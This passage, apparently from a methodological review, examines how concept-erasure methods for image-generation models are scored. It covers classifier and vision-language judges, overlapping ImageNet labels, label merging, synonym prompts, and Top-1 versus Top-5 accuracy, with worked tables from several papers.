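$$\text{JSI} = \frac{|L_P \cap L_{GT}|}{|L_P \cup L_{GT}|},$$

the number of objects in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The averages over the four objects were:

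| Pictures from | ML-Decoder | CLIP | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.970 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| ESD | 0.698 | 0.519 | 0.395 |
| MACE | 0.681 | 0.488 | 0.354 |
| UCE | 0.653 | 0.515 | 0.355 |
| Average of the three methods | 0.678 | 0.507 | 0.368 |

All three classifiers were nearly perfect on the unedited model and much worse on the edited ones. ShareGPT4V fell from first place to last, so a tester who had compared the three only on the unedited model would have chosen the one that did worst on the edited models. Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder, so the EMMA results for objects in the previous section all come from ML-Decoder.

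It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the edits. The unedited model was given only prompts that named the object, while the edited models were also given descriptions, which can lead to busier scenes with more to get wrong. Running the unedited model on the descriptions too would have separated the two effects. ShareGPT4V's score of 1.000 is also surprisingly high. It means its free-form captions mentioned every COCO object in all 200 pictures and no others, which is plausible only if those pictures were very simple or the scoring considered only the named object.

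The Jaccard index also measures something other than what an erasure test needs. Wei and colleagues illustrate their procedure with the picture of the woman with bags, which came from a model with "backpack" erased. The human labels are person, handbag and backpack, so the edit had failed. From the objects that each candidate reported, we can work out the index:

| Classifier | Objects reported | Jaccard index | Right about the backpack? |
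|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | person, handbag, suitcase, backpack | 3/4 = 0.75 | yes |
| CLIP | handbag, suitcase, book, person | 2/5 = 0.40 | no |
| ShareGPT4V | backpack, cell phone | 1/4 = 0.25 | yes |

ShareGPT4V has the lowest index even though it correctly identified whether the target was present, the only result that counts towards erased accuracy. CLIP got this wrong but has a higher index. ML-Decoder could therefore be wrong about the target in far fewer than a third of the pictures, despite its average of 0.678.

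Successful edits can also lower the index when they leave nothing to label. If an edit replaces a cat with empty sky, the human list is empty, and a single false label anywhere in the picture makes the index zero. If the classifier correctly reports nothing, the index is zero divided by zero, and its value depends on convention.

For each classifier in the table, the scores for the three methods lie within 0.045 of each other. This is reassuring because errors of similar size distort the absolute figures more than the ranking of the methods. They could still distort the ranking if a classifier mostly missed objects in one method's images and mostly detected objects that weren't there in another's, since the Jaccard index doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error.

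### The case for asking a yes-or-no question

In the TILDE paper, George and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a fairly small vision-language model, as their main judge instead of an ImageNet classifier. They ask the model whether each picture contains the concept. One reason for this choice is that an ImageNet classifier has no label for Brad Pitt, Pikachu or Monet's style, so it can test only the erasure of things in ImageNet. The available style classifiers don't help much, because the best-known set comes with a benchmark whose "Van Gogh" pictures look quite different from Van Gogh's paintings.

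These points settle the matter for styles and people, but they don't apply to a test with churches and golf balls. For that test, the relevant claim by George and colleagues is that classifiers trained on photographs do noticeably worse on generated pictures, because the lighting, backgrounds and composition can be unnatural even when a person would recognise the object at once. Liu and colleagues' figures support this for parachutes but not for churches.

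George and colleagues checked the claim on pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion model and on other unfamiliar images. They report that conventional classifiers often gave wrong or inconsistent labels, and that Qwen's answers agreed much better with what they saw. They give no error rates for either. The pictures they describe also came from the unedited model, for which even the captioning model had a perfect score in EMMA's comparison.

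Their results do put an upper limit on how often Qwen misses a concept that is present. On the unedited model, accuracy was 89%, so Qwen answered "no" for about 11% of the pictures that should have shown the concept. Some of those answers were presumably correct, because the generator doesn't always draw what the prompt asks for. Qwen therefore missed the concept in at most about 11% of the pictures, averaged over objects, characters and styles. The 89% figure doesn't measure false alarms, where Qwen answers "yes" although the concept is absent, and those errors matter most after a successful edit. A judge inclined to answer "yes" would make every edit look weaker and every retained class look better preserved.

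In an earlier paper from the same group, *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) removed ten concepts one after another and used the same judge. When they repeated the scoring with other vision-language models, the main results changed by at most 2%, and the ranking of their method against the others stayed the same. That change is small compared with the gap on concepts related to the erased ones, where their method scored 0.72 after ten removals and the next best scored 0.62. It matters more for the removal scores, where their method and concept ablation tied at 0.90.

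This rules out the ranking depending on a quirk of Qwen. It can't show that the models' labels match people's, because different models may make the same mistakes. If they all label any white ball on grass as a golf ball, replacing one model with another leaves the score unchanged.

EMMA's low score for ShareGPT4V is weak evidence against yes-or-no judges. A caption can leave out a backpack simply because it describes other things in the image, whereas a direct question requires an answer about the backpack. EraseEval also relies on captions, but it guards against false alarms by requiring a separate detector to find the object too, which leads to more misses. If the caption and the detector each caught 90% of the objects and made their errors independently, both would catch only 81%.

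A classifier that only detects whether the object is present can't distinguish a clean removal from a ruined image, even if it is always correct, because the object is absent from both. The TILDE paper reports that the MACE model with Brad Pitt erased scores 1.00 for forgetting but 0.02 for drawing unrelated things.

### Where classifiers disagree with each other and with people

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier's result may not match what people see. Their main evidence is a figure with images for which the classifier gave similar results, although the target is much more visible in some than in others. They didn't run a user study or count how often this happens, so the figure shows only that the problem exists.

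Their results contain stronger evidence, because they scored the same pictures with two classifiers. One came from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and the other was CLIP, which chose between the target's name and an empty phrase. The pictures came from SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion that needs one to four denoising steps. The table shows the percentage of four-step pictures in which each classifier still detected the object. SAEUron suppresses the target while the model is running, and Concept Acupuncturist, their own method, retrains a single block of the model.

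| Model | Church, classifier | Church, CLIP | Parachute, classifier | Parachute, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.2 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| ESD | 96.4 | 87.2 | 17.2 | 67.6 |
| UCE | 92.8 | 92.4 | 63.6 | 87.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 78.4 | 56.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| SAEUron | 80.0 | 49.6 | 82.4 | 74.8 |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 29.6 | 18.8 | 54.0 | 74.4 |

The classifier and CLIP give detection rates within five percentage points of each other on the unedited model. On ESD's parachutes the rates are 50 points apart, so the two must have labelled at least half of the pictures differently. Neither is consistently stricter, since CLIP detected more parachutes than the classifier in ESD's pictures but fewer churches in SAEUron's. The ranking of the methods also differs, with UCE third of five for parachutes using the classifier but last using CLIP.

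Xiahou and colleagues looked at ESD's parachute pictures and found them "dense, abstract, and cartoonish", which may explain why the classifier and CLIP disagree. A classifier trained on photographs and ordinary generated pictures was trained on few cartoon parachutes, while CLIP only has to score "parachute" as a better description than nothing at all. Someone would have to count the parachutes by eye to establish which result is more accurate.

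People would need a rule for judging whether an object has been removed. In some of Concept Acupuncturist's own pictures, the parachute's shape is gone but pieces of its fabric remain. Whether that counts as a parachute depends on the purpose of the edit, and two careful people could disagree. Half-removed objects like these are rare in the unedited model's pictures, which is one reason a classifier's accuracy on those pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on edited ones.

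Xiahou and colleagues propose supplementing the classifiers with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. They check which 20 features are most active before and after the edit. A good edit should change the top features for prompts about the target and leave them unchanged for other prompts. On parachutes, ESD scored 0.93 out of 1 by this measure, higher than their own method's 0.85. This is consistent with the classifier result that ESD's edit was effective, but it doesn't show whether the pictures contain parachutes, because turning photographs into cartoons would change the active features too. They also note that the measure may favour methods like theirs, which are built on the same kind of features.

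People could check any of these classifiers directly by looking at pictures from each edited model and recording whether the target is present. Comparing their labels with the classifier's would give its sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for each method. Wei and colleagues' 600 hand-labelled pictures already provide these labels for bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants. Rescoring the three classifiers on the erased object alone, instead of the full list of objects, would replace the Jaccard figures with error rates that a tester could use.

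## Category names that overlap

Sensitivity and false-positive rates are both calculated as if each picture had one right label. But for some objects, two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels mean much the same thing. The classifier may recognize a cassette player but rank "tape player" first, and a tester who looks only for "cassette player" then records the object as missing.

### The cassette player

ImageNet has separate classes for "cassette player" and "tape player", although most machines that fit one name also fit the other. The baseline accuracy for cassette players therefore differs greatly between Top-1 and Top-5 scoring.

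| Source | Unedited model | What counts as a hit | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ESD experiment | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | "cassette player" first | 15.6 |
| Bui and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | "cassette player" first | 5.4 |
| Bui and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | "cassette player" in the first five | 96.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | any label in a merged group first | 78.0 |
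| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | any label in a merged group first | 60.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | FLUX | any label in a merged group first | 39.0 |

The 15.6% and the 5.4% should match, because each comes from a ResNet-50's first guesses on 500 pictures by the same model. The gap, 78 pictures against 27, is far too large for chance. More likely, small differences in the prompt or the classifier version changed which of two equally fitting labels ranked first. The Top-5 figure from Bui and colleagues shows that the generator isn't the problem, because "cassette player" is among the classifier's first five guesses for nearly every picture.

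In the ESD experiment, the edit reduced accuracy on cassette players from 15.6% to 0.6%, or from 78 pictures in 500 to three. This drop is weak evidence of removal, because the other 422 pictures already counted as free of cassette players before the edit. The three remaining hits could come from a model that no longer draws tape machines at all or from one that draws them in every picture.

A rough calculation shows how small a change could produce the drop. Let $m$ be the raw number for "cassette player" minus the raw number for its strongest rival, so that the picture is a hit when $m > 0$. Suppose that $m$ follows a normal distribution across pictures, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

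$$\Pr(m > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 15.6% means that $\mu = -1.01\sigma$, and 0.6% means that $\mu = -2.51\sigma$. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations is enough, and a slight change in the look of the machines might cause it if the strongest rival is "tape player". For the French horn, which fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, the same calculation gives a shift of 5.3 standard deviations.

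An edit could even get a good score without doing anything useful. When Bui and colleagues prompted the unedited model for a "tape deck" and a "cassette deck", the classifier's first guess was "cassette player" for 5.0% and 0.0% of the pictures, respectively. An edit that merely made the words "cassette player" produce a cassette deck would therefore have an erased accuracy of about zero on the first guess.

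The problem also distorts averages over several classes. On one of the five-class sets that Bui and colleagues erased together, the unedited model has an ESR-1 of 26.4%, and 18.9 of those points come from the cassette player. If the cassette player's baseline were 78.0%, as it is with merged labels, the ESR-1 would be about 12%.

### Duplicates, kinds and look-alikes

Labels can overlap for three different reasons, and each calls for different scoring.

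Near-duplicates are two names for one object. The tape machines are one example in ImageNet, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are another. Either label is right for the same picture, so a tester can treat the two as one without losing a useful distinction.

Overlapping names also affect ImageNet's own photographs, each of which has a single official label. For *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels from people and allowed more than one per photograph. Many photographs fitted several labels, some because they showed several objects and others because the classes were hard to tell apart. Recent classifiers improved on older ones by much less when scored against the new labels than against the original ones. Part of the apparent progress may have come from learning which of several acceptable names the original labels used. A classifier with a higher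 ImageNet score is therefore not necessarily better at finding cassette players.

Some category names are broader than others. ImageNet has no class for cats in general, only "tabby", "tiger cat", "Persian cat", "Siamese cat" and "Egyptian cat", so anyone who erases "cat" and scores the images with an ImageNet classifier has to combine at least these five classes. A prediction of "tabby" then means that the edit failed, but if the target is "tabby", a picture of some other cat does not count as a failure.

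Look-alikes are different things that a classifier confuses. Bui and colleagues measured this while choosing related concepts for their experiments. They generated 500 pictures of each of five objects with the unedited model and counted which other labels appeared among the classifier's top ten guesses. For pictures of churches, "monastery" appeared 445 times, "bell cote" (a small structure for a church's bells) 274 times and "dome" 134 times. For English springers, "Clumber spaniel" appeared 315 times, and for garbage trucks, "moving van" appeared 244 times.

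Competition of this kind probably explains the churches that the ResNet-50 missed in Liu and colleagues' test. It is harder to fix than near-duplicate categories, because moving vans and garbage trucks are different objects, and a tester who merges the two categories can no longer tell whether the edit replaced one with the other. Bell cotes pose a different problem because they sit on churches, so a good picture of one usually shows the other.

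### Erasing a cat

*Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to narrower names and look-alikes when a method erases a broad word. Its benchmark, EraseBench, gives each target some "paraphrases", which should disappear with it, and some "similar" concepts, which should survive. For "cat", the paraphrases are kitten, tabby and British shorthair. All three are kinds of cat, so they should disappear too, but "paraphrase" is a misleading name for them.

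They wrote at least ten prompts for each name, generated ten pictures from each prompt and had CLIP choose the best-fitting name for each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP chose the name in the prompt. The AdvUnlearn method trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back.

| Model | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
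|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 18 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 19 | 37 | 74 | 99 | 77 |

A test that used only the word "cat" would rate MACE and Receler as similar, with a recognisable cat in 7% of MACE's pictures and 5% of Receler's. But MACE still drew a recognisable British shorthair in 45% of the pictures and a kitten in 31%. AdvUnlearn removed most cats and tabbies but hardly any kittens. Receler removed all four kinds of cat, but it also removed most lynxes, tigers and panthers.

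Whether Receler did well depends on what "cat" means. The lynx and the tiger belong to the cat family, so a zoologist might say that Receler was right to remove them. EraseBench counts the loss of both as damage, which is closer to everyday usage. Over the benchmark's ten targets of this type, Receler averaged 8% on the target's name and 20% on the paraphrases. AdvUnlearn was about as good on the name, at 9%, but worse on the paraphrases, at 39%.

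The lists for the other targets can be arbitrary. Amara and colleagues asked a language model for three paraphrases and four similar concepts for each target, then removed any that image generators struggled to draw. For "bear", a method should erase the grizzly, the polar bear and the spectacled bear but keep the panda. The giant panda is also a bear, so a method that erases bears consistently loses points.

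EraseBench has a case similar to the cassette player. When the unedited model was prompted for a goat, CLIP labeled only 37% of the pictures "goat", but it chose the matching label for 98% of the "Nubian goat" pictures and 94% of the "Boer goat" pictures. CLIP was probably assigning some of the "goat" pictures to the narrower categories. After the edits, the score for "goat" was between 0% and 4%, which looks like near-perfect removal, but the baseline was already low.

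The result for "seal" is even stranger, because its score rose from 53% before any edit to 68% with ESD, 67% with MACE and 74% with UCE. The three methods are unlikely to have made the model better at drawing the animal they were removing. Perhaps the edited models drew seals without the details that distinguish a harbour seal or a fur seal, so the general name fit best. Counting every kind of seal as a seal would stop the comparison from depending on how CLIP divides images among the seal categories.

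### A hierarchy of names

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) replaced hand-made lists with a tree. Its benchmark, SEE, sorts 79 everyday objects from COCO into 11 broad classes such as "vehicle", "animal" and "food". Each object branches into versions with a size, a colour, a material or some combination, so "vehicle" leads to "car", then "red car" and eventually "small red wooden car". Each object has 64 prompts, for a total of 5,056.

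The tree settles what an edit should remove. If the target is $e$, the erase set is

$$\mathcal{E}(e) = \{e\} \cup \{\text{everything below } e \text{ in the tree}\},$$

and the model should keep everything else. Erasing "car" should remove red cars but leave buses. By this definition, all six methods that Saha and colleagues tested did badly with broad targets. After an edit that erased "vehicle", CLIP still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures from prompts for particular vehicles, compared with 96% for the unedited model. For seven of the 11 broad classes, every method left at least 80%. On the other four (accessory, kitchen, electronic and indoor), the figures ranged from 57% to 82%.

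Some of these failures matter more than others. COCO's broad classes exist partly to organize its narrower ones. "Outdoor" contains traffic lights, fire hydrants and benches, but a person who types "outdoor" is not asking for a fire hydrant. Because the methods connect a word with the images it produces, there is little reason to expect an edit on "outdoor" to affect hydrants. "Vehicle" and "food" are better tests, because a person who wanted a model without vehicles would object to a car.

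It is safer to erase the narrower names too. However, when Saha and colleagues erased all the variants of "couch" at once, the models still generated couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better.

The tree doesn't determine how to score a picture when the prompt names a broader category and the model draws the removed object. If the target is "red car", "car" lies above it in the tree and is a name to keep, so the edited model should still draw cars. But if it draws a red car for the prompt "a car", the picture counts as good preservation even though it shows what the edit was supposed to remove. The same can happen with English springers when the prompt is "a dog". A tester would have to check both whether each picture shows a dog and whether that dog is an English springer.

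### Merging labels

Label merging means scoring several category names as one. Zhang and colleagues merge names that are "visually or semantically close", such as "cassette player", "tape player" and "tape". They describe the result as stricter than earlier protocols. This is true for erased accuracy, because an edit must remove the object under all of its names. But merging makes the test easier for retained accuracy, because the classifier's answer is correct if it matches any of the merged names.

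Zhang and colleagues also say that merging makes the baseline notably higher. Their average over the ten classes is 85.9%, compared with 78.0% from the unmerged figures of Bui and colleagues. But merging seems to have changed the result for only one object, the cassette player, which accounts for 7.3 of the 7.9 points. The other nine baselines differ by at most eight points, some upwards and some downwards. The church baseline is 84.0% in one paper and 84.4% in the other, which would be surprising if Zhang and colleagues had merged "church" with "monastery".

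Even for cassette players, the grouping works much better with some generators than with others. FLUX scored only 39.0% on cassette players, compared with 82% to 100% on the other nine classes. Either FLUX often generates something else, or it generates cassette players that the classifier labels with a name outside the group, such as "radio". Listing the top-ranked labels for the other 61% of images would show which. Without that list, a fall from 39.0% to zero on FLUX is weaker evidence of removal than a fall from 78.0% to zero on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

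Once the group is fixed, the tester still has to decide how to score it. Let $G$ be the set of merged labels and $p_j$ the score of label $j$. One rule accepts any label in the group, so the picture is a hit if

$$\arg\max_j p_j \in G.$$

The other adds up the group's scores and compares the total with the best label outside it:

$$\sum_{j \in G} p_j > \max_{j \notin G} p_j.$$

The description by Zhang and colleagues is compatible with both. The two rules can disagree, as these invented scores show:

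| Label | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| cassette player | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| tape player | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| radio | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| loudspeaker | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| all others together | 0.15 | 0.09 |

In picture A, "radio" ranks first with 0.35, so the object counts as absent if the tester accepts any label in the group. But the scores for the two tape machines add up to 0.45, so the object counts as present if the tester adds the scores. Adding the scores suits near-duplicates better, because the classifier has divided its score for a tape machine between two names.

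Adding scores never turns a hit into a miss as long as the tester merges only the target's labels. If the top label is in the group, the group's total is at least as high as that label's score, which is higher than any score outside the group. Merging other labels too can turn a hit into a miss. In picture B, "cassette player" ranks first, and the tape machines' total of 0.36 is higher than the score for "radio". But if the tester also combines "radio" and "loudspeaker", their total is 0.55, and the picture counts as a miss.

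Adding scores gives large groups of labels an unfair advantage. If a picture of a wolf scores 0.30 for "timber wolf" and 0.005 for each of 100 dog breeds, the dog scores add up to 0.50, and the tester records a dog even though no breed scored above 0.005. For a group that large, it is safer to require that one of its labels rank first.

### Who decides what counts as the same object

A classifier can't determine whether an image from an overlapping category counts as a failure, because that depends on what the person who requested the edit wanted to remove. Tape players should count as failures if that person wants no tape machines in any picture, but another breed of dog should not if they want the model to draw a different breed in place of English springers.

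Merging too many categories makes legitimate replacements look like failed erasures. AGE deliberately replaces the target with a closely related concept, because Bui and colleagues found that this best preserves the model's other concepts. Suppose an edited model receives 500 prompts for an English springer and generates 480 Clumber spaniels, 20 other things and no springers. If the classifier makes no mistakes, erased accuracy is 0% under the target's own label and 96% if the tester has merged the spaniel categories. A method that replaced the dog with a plain grey rectangle would score 0% under both rules, so the cruder edit would do better on the merged test.

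The same problem would arise with replacements that the testers choose by hand. Following suggestions from ChatGPT, Zhang and colleagues had UCE and their own method replace churches with temples and garbage trucks with buses. A tester who merged all places of worship, or all large vehicles, into one category would count those edits as failures even when they made the intended replacement.

Some replacements are so close to the original object that reasonable people would disagree about whether it has been removed. Bui and colleagues ran AGE's search over several lists of candidate replacements. With ImageNet's class names as candidates, the edited model had an ESR-1 of 97.1% and an ESR-5 of 93.5%. With a list of similar objects from ChatGPT, the figures were 83.6% and 41.8%. For "church", the search over the ChatGPT list passed through "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Bui and colleagues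 treat the result as weak erasure, and for most purposes they are probably right. But ImageNet has no class for chapels, and the classifier labels most of them "church", so the model would score just as poorly on this test even if the user wanted chapels in place of churches.

The merged group of Zhang and colleagues also includes "tape", which raises a similar question. ImageNet has no "tape" class, and the nearest is "cassette", which goes into the player. If they meant that class, a model that generates a loose cassette on a table counts as having failed to erase the cassette player. That choice is defensible, but it does more than remove a duplicate name.

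Because these choices can change which method scores best, testers should choose the groups before they see any edited pictures, and publish them. They can also report the score for the target's own label alongside the merged one without running the classifier again, since both come from the same output.

### Prompting with synonyms

Names overlap in prompts as well as in the classifier's list. If someone erases "garbage truck", a user can still ask for a "trash truck". Bui and colleagues looked for synonyms of the ten Imagenette classes with ChatGPT, a thesaurus and an image search, then checked each candidate on the unedited model. They kept a synonym if the original label was among the classifier's top five guesses in more than 50% of the pictures.

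On the kept synonyms, the unedited model scored 58.5% on the first guess and 92.5% on the first five, compared with 78.0% and 97.6% on the original names. The fall on the first guess varied widely between classes. Trash trucks, chapels and petrol pumps scored about as well as they did under their original names, or better. The French horn dropped from 99.6% to an average of 31% over "brass horn", "double horn" and "German horn", and the English springer dropped from 92.4% to 48%. These two classes account for about 60% of the total fall.

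The 50% rule explains part of this, because it accepts any name whose pictures the classifier often confuses with the target, including names of things that only look similar. "Welsh springer spaniel" passed because "English springer" was among the classifier's first five guesses for 72.5% of the pictures, although it was the first guess for only 2.5%. "English cocker spaniel" passed with 77.5%. Both are separate breeds with their own ImageNet classes. "Paraglider" passed as a synonym for "parachute" with a perfect score.

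Bui and colleagues then used the synonyms to prompt models that had five classes erased. This table gives Top-5 accuracy, converted from ESR-5 for the erased classes, so lower is better in the two middle columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Model | Erased, original name | Erased, synonyms | Retained, original name | Retained, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.6 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 92.5 |
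| ESD | 11.1 | 18.4 | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.8 | 49.5 | 43.8 |
| Concept ablation | 3.2 | 32.6 | 66.5 | 80.3 |
| MACE | 2.4 | 15.3 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| AGE | 4.3 | 37.7 | 95.6 | 90.0 |

Concept ablation, MACE and AGE are within two percentage points of each other on the original names. On synonyms, MACE still produces the object less than half as often as either of the other two. AGE goes from 4.3% to 37.7%, the largest increase of the five methods. UCE removes the object almost completely when prompted with synonyms, but it also fails on about half of the retained classes, so some of its success may come from general damage to the model.

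Bui and colleagues judge AGE the best overall because it preserves so much, though they grant that MACE erases more. They describe the trade-off fairly, but whether AGE is best depends on how much the synonyms matter. AGE lets through more than a third of the synonyms, which is a serious failure for a user who wants garbage trucks removed whatever people call them.

The doubtful synonyms weaken that result only a little. An edited model that draws a correct Welsh springer spaniel when asked for one is working as intended, but it counts as a failure whenever "English springer" is among the classifier's top five predictions. If every class has equal weight and the edited model draws the two other spaniels and the paraglider as accurately as the unedited model does, these three names account for about nine of AGE's 37.7 points. The rest comes from names such as "tape deck", "cathedral" and "refuse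 truck", which most people would expect the edit to cover.

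## Counting the first guess or the first five

Merging labels requires someone to list the names to merge. A tester can avoid this by checking the classifier's first five guesses, because "cassette player" is nearly always among them even when "tape player" ranks first. But checking five guesses instead of one makes the test harder to pass on the target class and easier on the retained classes.

A label that ranks first is also among the first five, so every Top-1 hit is a Top-5 hit too. Let $B(c)$ be the share of pictures in which the label $c$ ranks anywhere from second to fifth. Then

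$$A_5(c) = A_1(c) + B(c),$$

and $B(c)$ can't be negative. On the target class, every hit counts against the edit, so Top-5 can only make the edit look worse. On a retained class, every hit counts in its favour, so Top-5 can only make it look better. Calling one of the two counts "stricter" therefore means little unless we say which classes we have in mind.

### Two papers with opposite advice

Bui and colleagues argue in the AGE paper that Top-5 is more reliable for checking whether an object is present. Many ImageNet classes look alike, and a classifier can easily mistake one dog breed for another, so the right label may be among the top five without being first. Zhang and colleagues report only Top-1, which they call "stricter and more discriminative". They say that earlier studies often relied on Top-5, citing the AGE paper.

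Gandikota and colleagues counted only the classifier's first guess in the original ESD experiment. The 2024 paper in which Bui and colleagues introduced AP reports both Top-1 and Top-5 scores, and so does the AGE paper in its main comparison of methods. When the AGE paper examines how erasing one object affects others, it uses Top-5 as its main measure.

On the retained classes, Top-1 is indeed the stricter count, because the right label has to come first. On the target class it is the more lenient one. Suppose an edit turns churches into buildings for which the classifier ranks "monastery" first and "church" second. Top-1 records a complete success and Top-5 a complete failure. (The merged labels that Zhang and colleagues use make the target side harder again, but only for objects with a near-duplicate name.)

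The argument for Top-5 also has a weakness, because it assumes that the picture is right and the classifier is wrong. That is fair for the unedited model, but after an edit the picture may show another breed. If a damaged model draws English setters whenever someone asks for a springer, Top-5 may still count those pictures as springers.

For erased classes, low Top-5 accuracy is better evidence of removal than low Top-1 accuracy, and high Top-1 accuracy is better evidence of failure than high Top-5 accuracy. For retained classes, high Top-1 accuracy is good evidence that the model can still draw them, and low Top-5 accuracy is good evidence of damage.

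### Both counts on the same pictures

The main table of the AGE paper covers four sets of five Imagenette classes, with 500 pictures per class. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | ESR-1 | ESR-5 | PSR-1 | PSR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.0 | 2.4 | 78.0 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 95.5 | 88.9 | 41.2 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100 | 100 | 23.4 | 49.5 |
| Concept ablation | 98.4 | 96.8 | 44.2 | 66.5 |
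| MACE | 99.3 | 97.6 | 47.4 | 72.8 |
| AP | 98.6 | 96.1 | 55.2 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 98.1 | 95.7 | 73.6 | 95.6 |

The four sets together contain 10,000 pictures of objects that the edit should have removed. With ESD, the classifier names the object as its first guess in about 450 of them, and among its first five guesses in about 1,110. ESD therefore fails on about one picture in 22 when measured by ESR-1, but one in nine when measured by ESR-5.

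The methods rank almost the same whether the first guess or the first five are counted. Concept ablation and AP swap places on erasure, but they are less than one percentage point apart under either scoring, and the order on preservation doesn't change. The size of the gaps does change. Excluding UCE, the edited models are within 3.8 points of each other on ESR-1 and within 8.7 on ESR-5.

The table also shows that Top-1 doesn't always give the larger drop from the baseline, which is how Zhang and colleagues report preservation, even though it always gives the lower retained accuracy. MACE loses 30.6 points on Top-1 and 24.8 on Top-5, while ESD loses 36.8 and 41.5. ESD's drop is larger on Top-5 because the share of retained pictures with the right label ranked second to fifth also fell, from 19.6% before the edit to 14.9% after it.

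Counting the first five guesses instead of only the first can reverse a ranking when two methods are close. In the five-object test by Pham and colleagues, ESD with their add-on beat plain AP on ESR-1, 0.954 to 0.922, but lost narrowly on ESR-5, 0.821 to 0.829. Plain ESD fell from 0.891 on ESR-1 to 0.754 on ESR-5. AdvUnlearn fell only from 1.000 to 0.990, so its pictures rarely kept enough of the object for the label to appear in the first five guesses.

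The gap widens when the prompts or targets involve more look-alikes. Bui and colleagues found that on the original names, MACE's success rate falls only from 99.3% to 97.6% when five guesses are counted instead of one. On synonyms, it falls from 98.1% to 84.7%, so counting only first guesses would hide nearly all of MACE's weakness there.

They also erased all 25 classes in NetFive at once. They built this test set from five ImageNet objects and four neighbours of each, such as a garbage truck with a moving van, a fire engine, an ambulance and a school bus. ESD's success rate was 90.6% on the first guess and 78.3% on the first five. AGE, with replacements chosen from ImageNet's class names, scored 84.7% and 65.6%, so it trailed ESD by 5.9 points on the first guess and 12.7 on the first five.

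Buildings were the worst group for both methods in that test. The classifier's first five guesses still included the erased building in 61.2% of AGE's pictures, compared with 14.4% for vehicles. The building group consists of church, monastery, bell cote, dome and library, and a single picture can easily show three of those.

### The widest gap

AGE chooses its replacements from a list the user supplies. Bui and colleagues tried four lists: ImageNet's 1,000 class names, the 3,000 most common English words according to Oxford, the 49,408 word fragments that CLIP uses, and a list from ChatGPT, which they asked for 100 objects that resemble the target but are not the target. They cut the longer lists to the 100 entries closest to the target. The targets were cassette player, church, garbage truck, parachute and French horn.

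| Candidates for the replacement | ESR-1 | ESR-5 | PSR-1 | PSR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 26.4 | 1.0 | 82.4 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet class names | 97.1 | 93.5 | 80.8 | 94.4 |
| Common English words | 93.5 | 87.7 | 66.9 | 85.4 |
| CLIP's word fragments | 93.4 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 87.6 |
| ChatGPT's similar objects | 83.6 | 41.8 | 80.9 | 96.5 |

Counting the classifier's first five guesses instead of only the first halves the success rate with the ChatGPT list, from 83.6% to 41.8%. With the other three lists, the rate falls by 3.6 to 8.4 points. The ChatGPT version is a mediocre edit that preserves other objects very well when judged by the first guess, but it fails more than half the time when the first five count.

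The close replacements explain most of this. The classifier is still likely to include "church" in its first five guesses for a picture of a chapel, an altar room or a shrine. Bui and colleagues saw similarly weak erasure for the garbage truck.

Chapels alone can't explain the fall, though. When the unedited model drew chapels, the classifier's first guess was "church" 80% of the time, so a model that turned every church into a chapel would already score badly on ESR-1. Altar rooms are a better explanation, because ImageNet has an altar class that could be the first guess, with "church" ranked a little lower.

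The other objects must have contributed too. An ESR-5 of 41.8% means that erased accuracy averaged 58.2% over five objects. Even if the classifier listed "church" for every picture from a church prompt, the other four objects would have to average about 48%. Cassette players could easily have reached that level. When the unedited model generated tape decks, "cassette player" was the classifier's first guess for 5% of the pictures and among its first five for all of them. An edit that turned every cassette player into a tape deck would alone produce 19 points of the 41.8-point gap between the two counts.

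So Top-5 exposed a real weakness that Top-1 understated, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the ChatGPT list. Every replacement from ImageNet's class names has its own label in the classifier, and that label can rank first and push the target's label down. A chapel or a tape deck has no label of its own, so the classifier has to use the closest one available.

### Correct replacements that count as failures

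Top-5 scoring counts the classifier's five highest-scoring labels, however confident the classifier is in the first. Suppose an edited model draws a perfect Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer, and the classifier gives "Clumber spaniel" a score of 0.97 and "English springer" 0.01. If 0.01 is still enough to put "English springer" in the top five, the tester records a failed erasure.

The table lists all the neighbour counts that Bui and colleagues used to build NetFive. These counts give a rough idea of how often similar labels appear together.

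| Pictures of | Neighbours among the first ten guesses (out of 500) |
|---|---|
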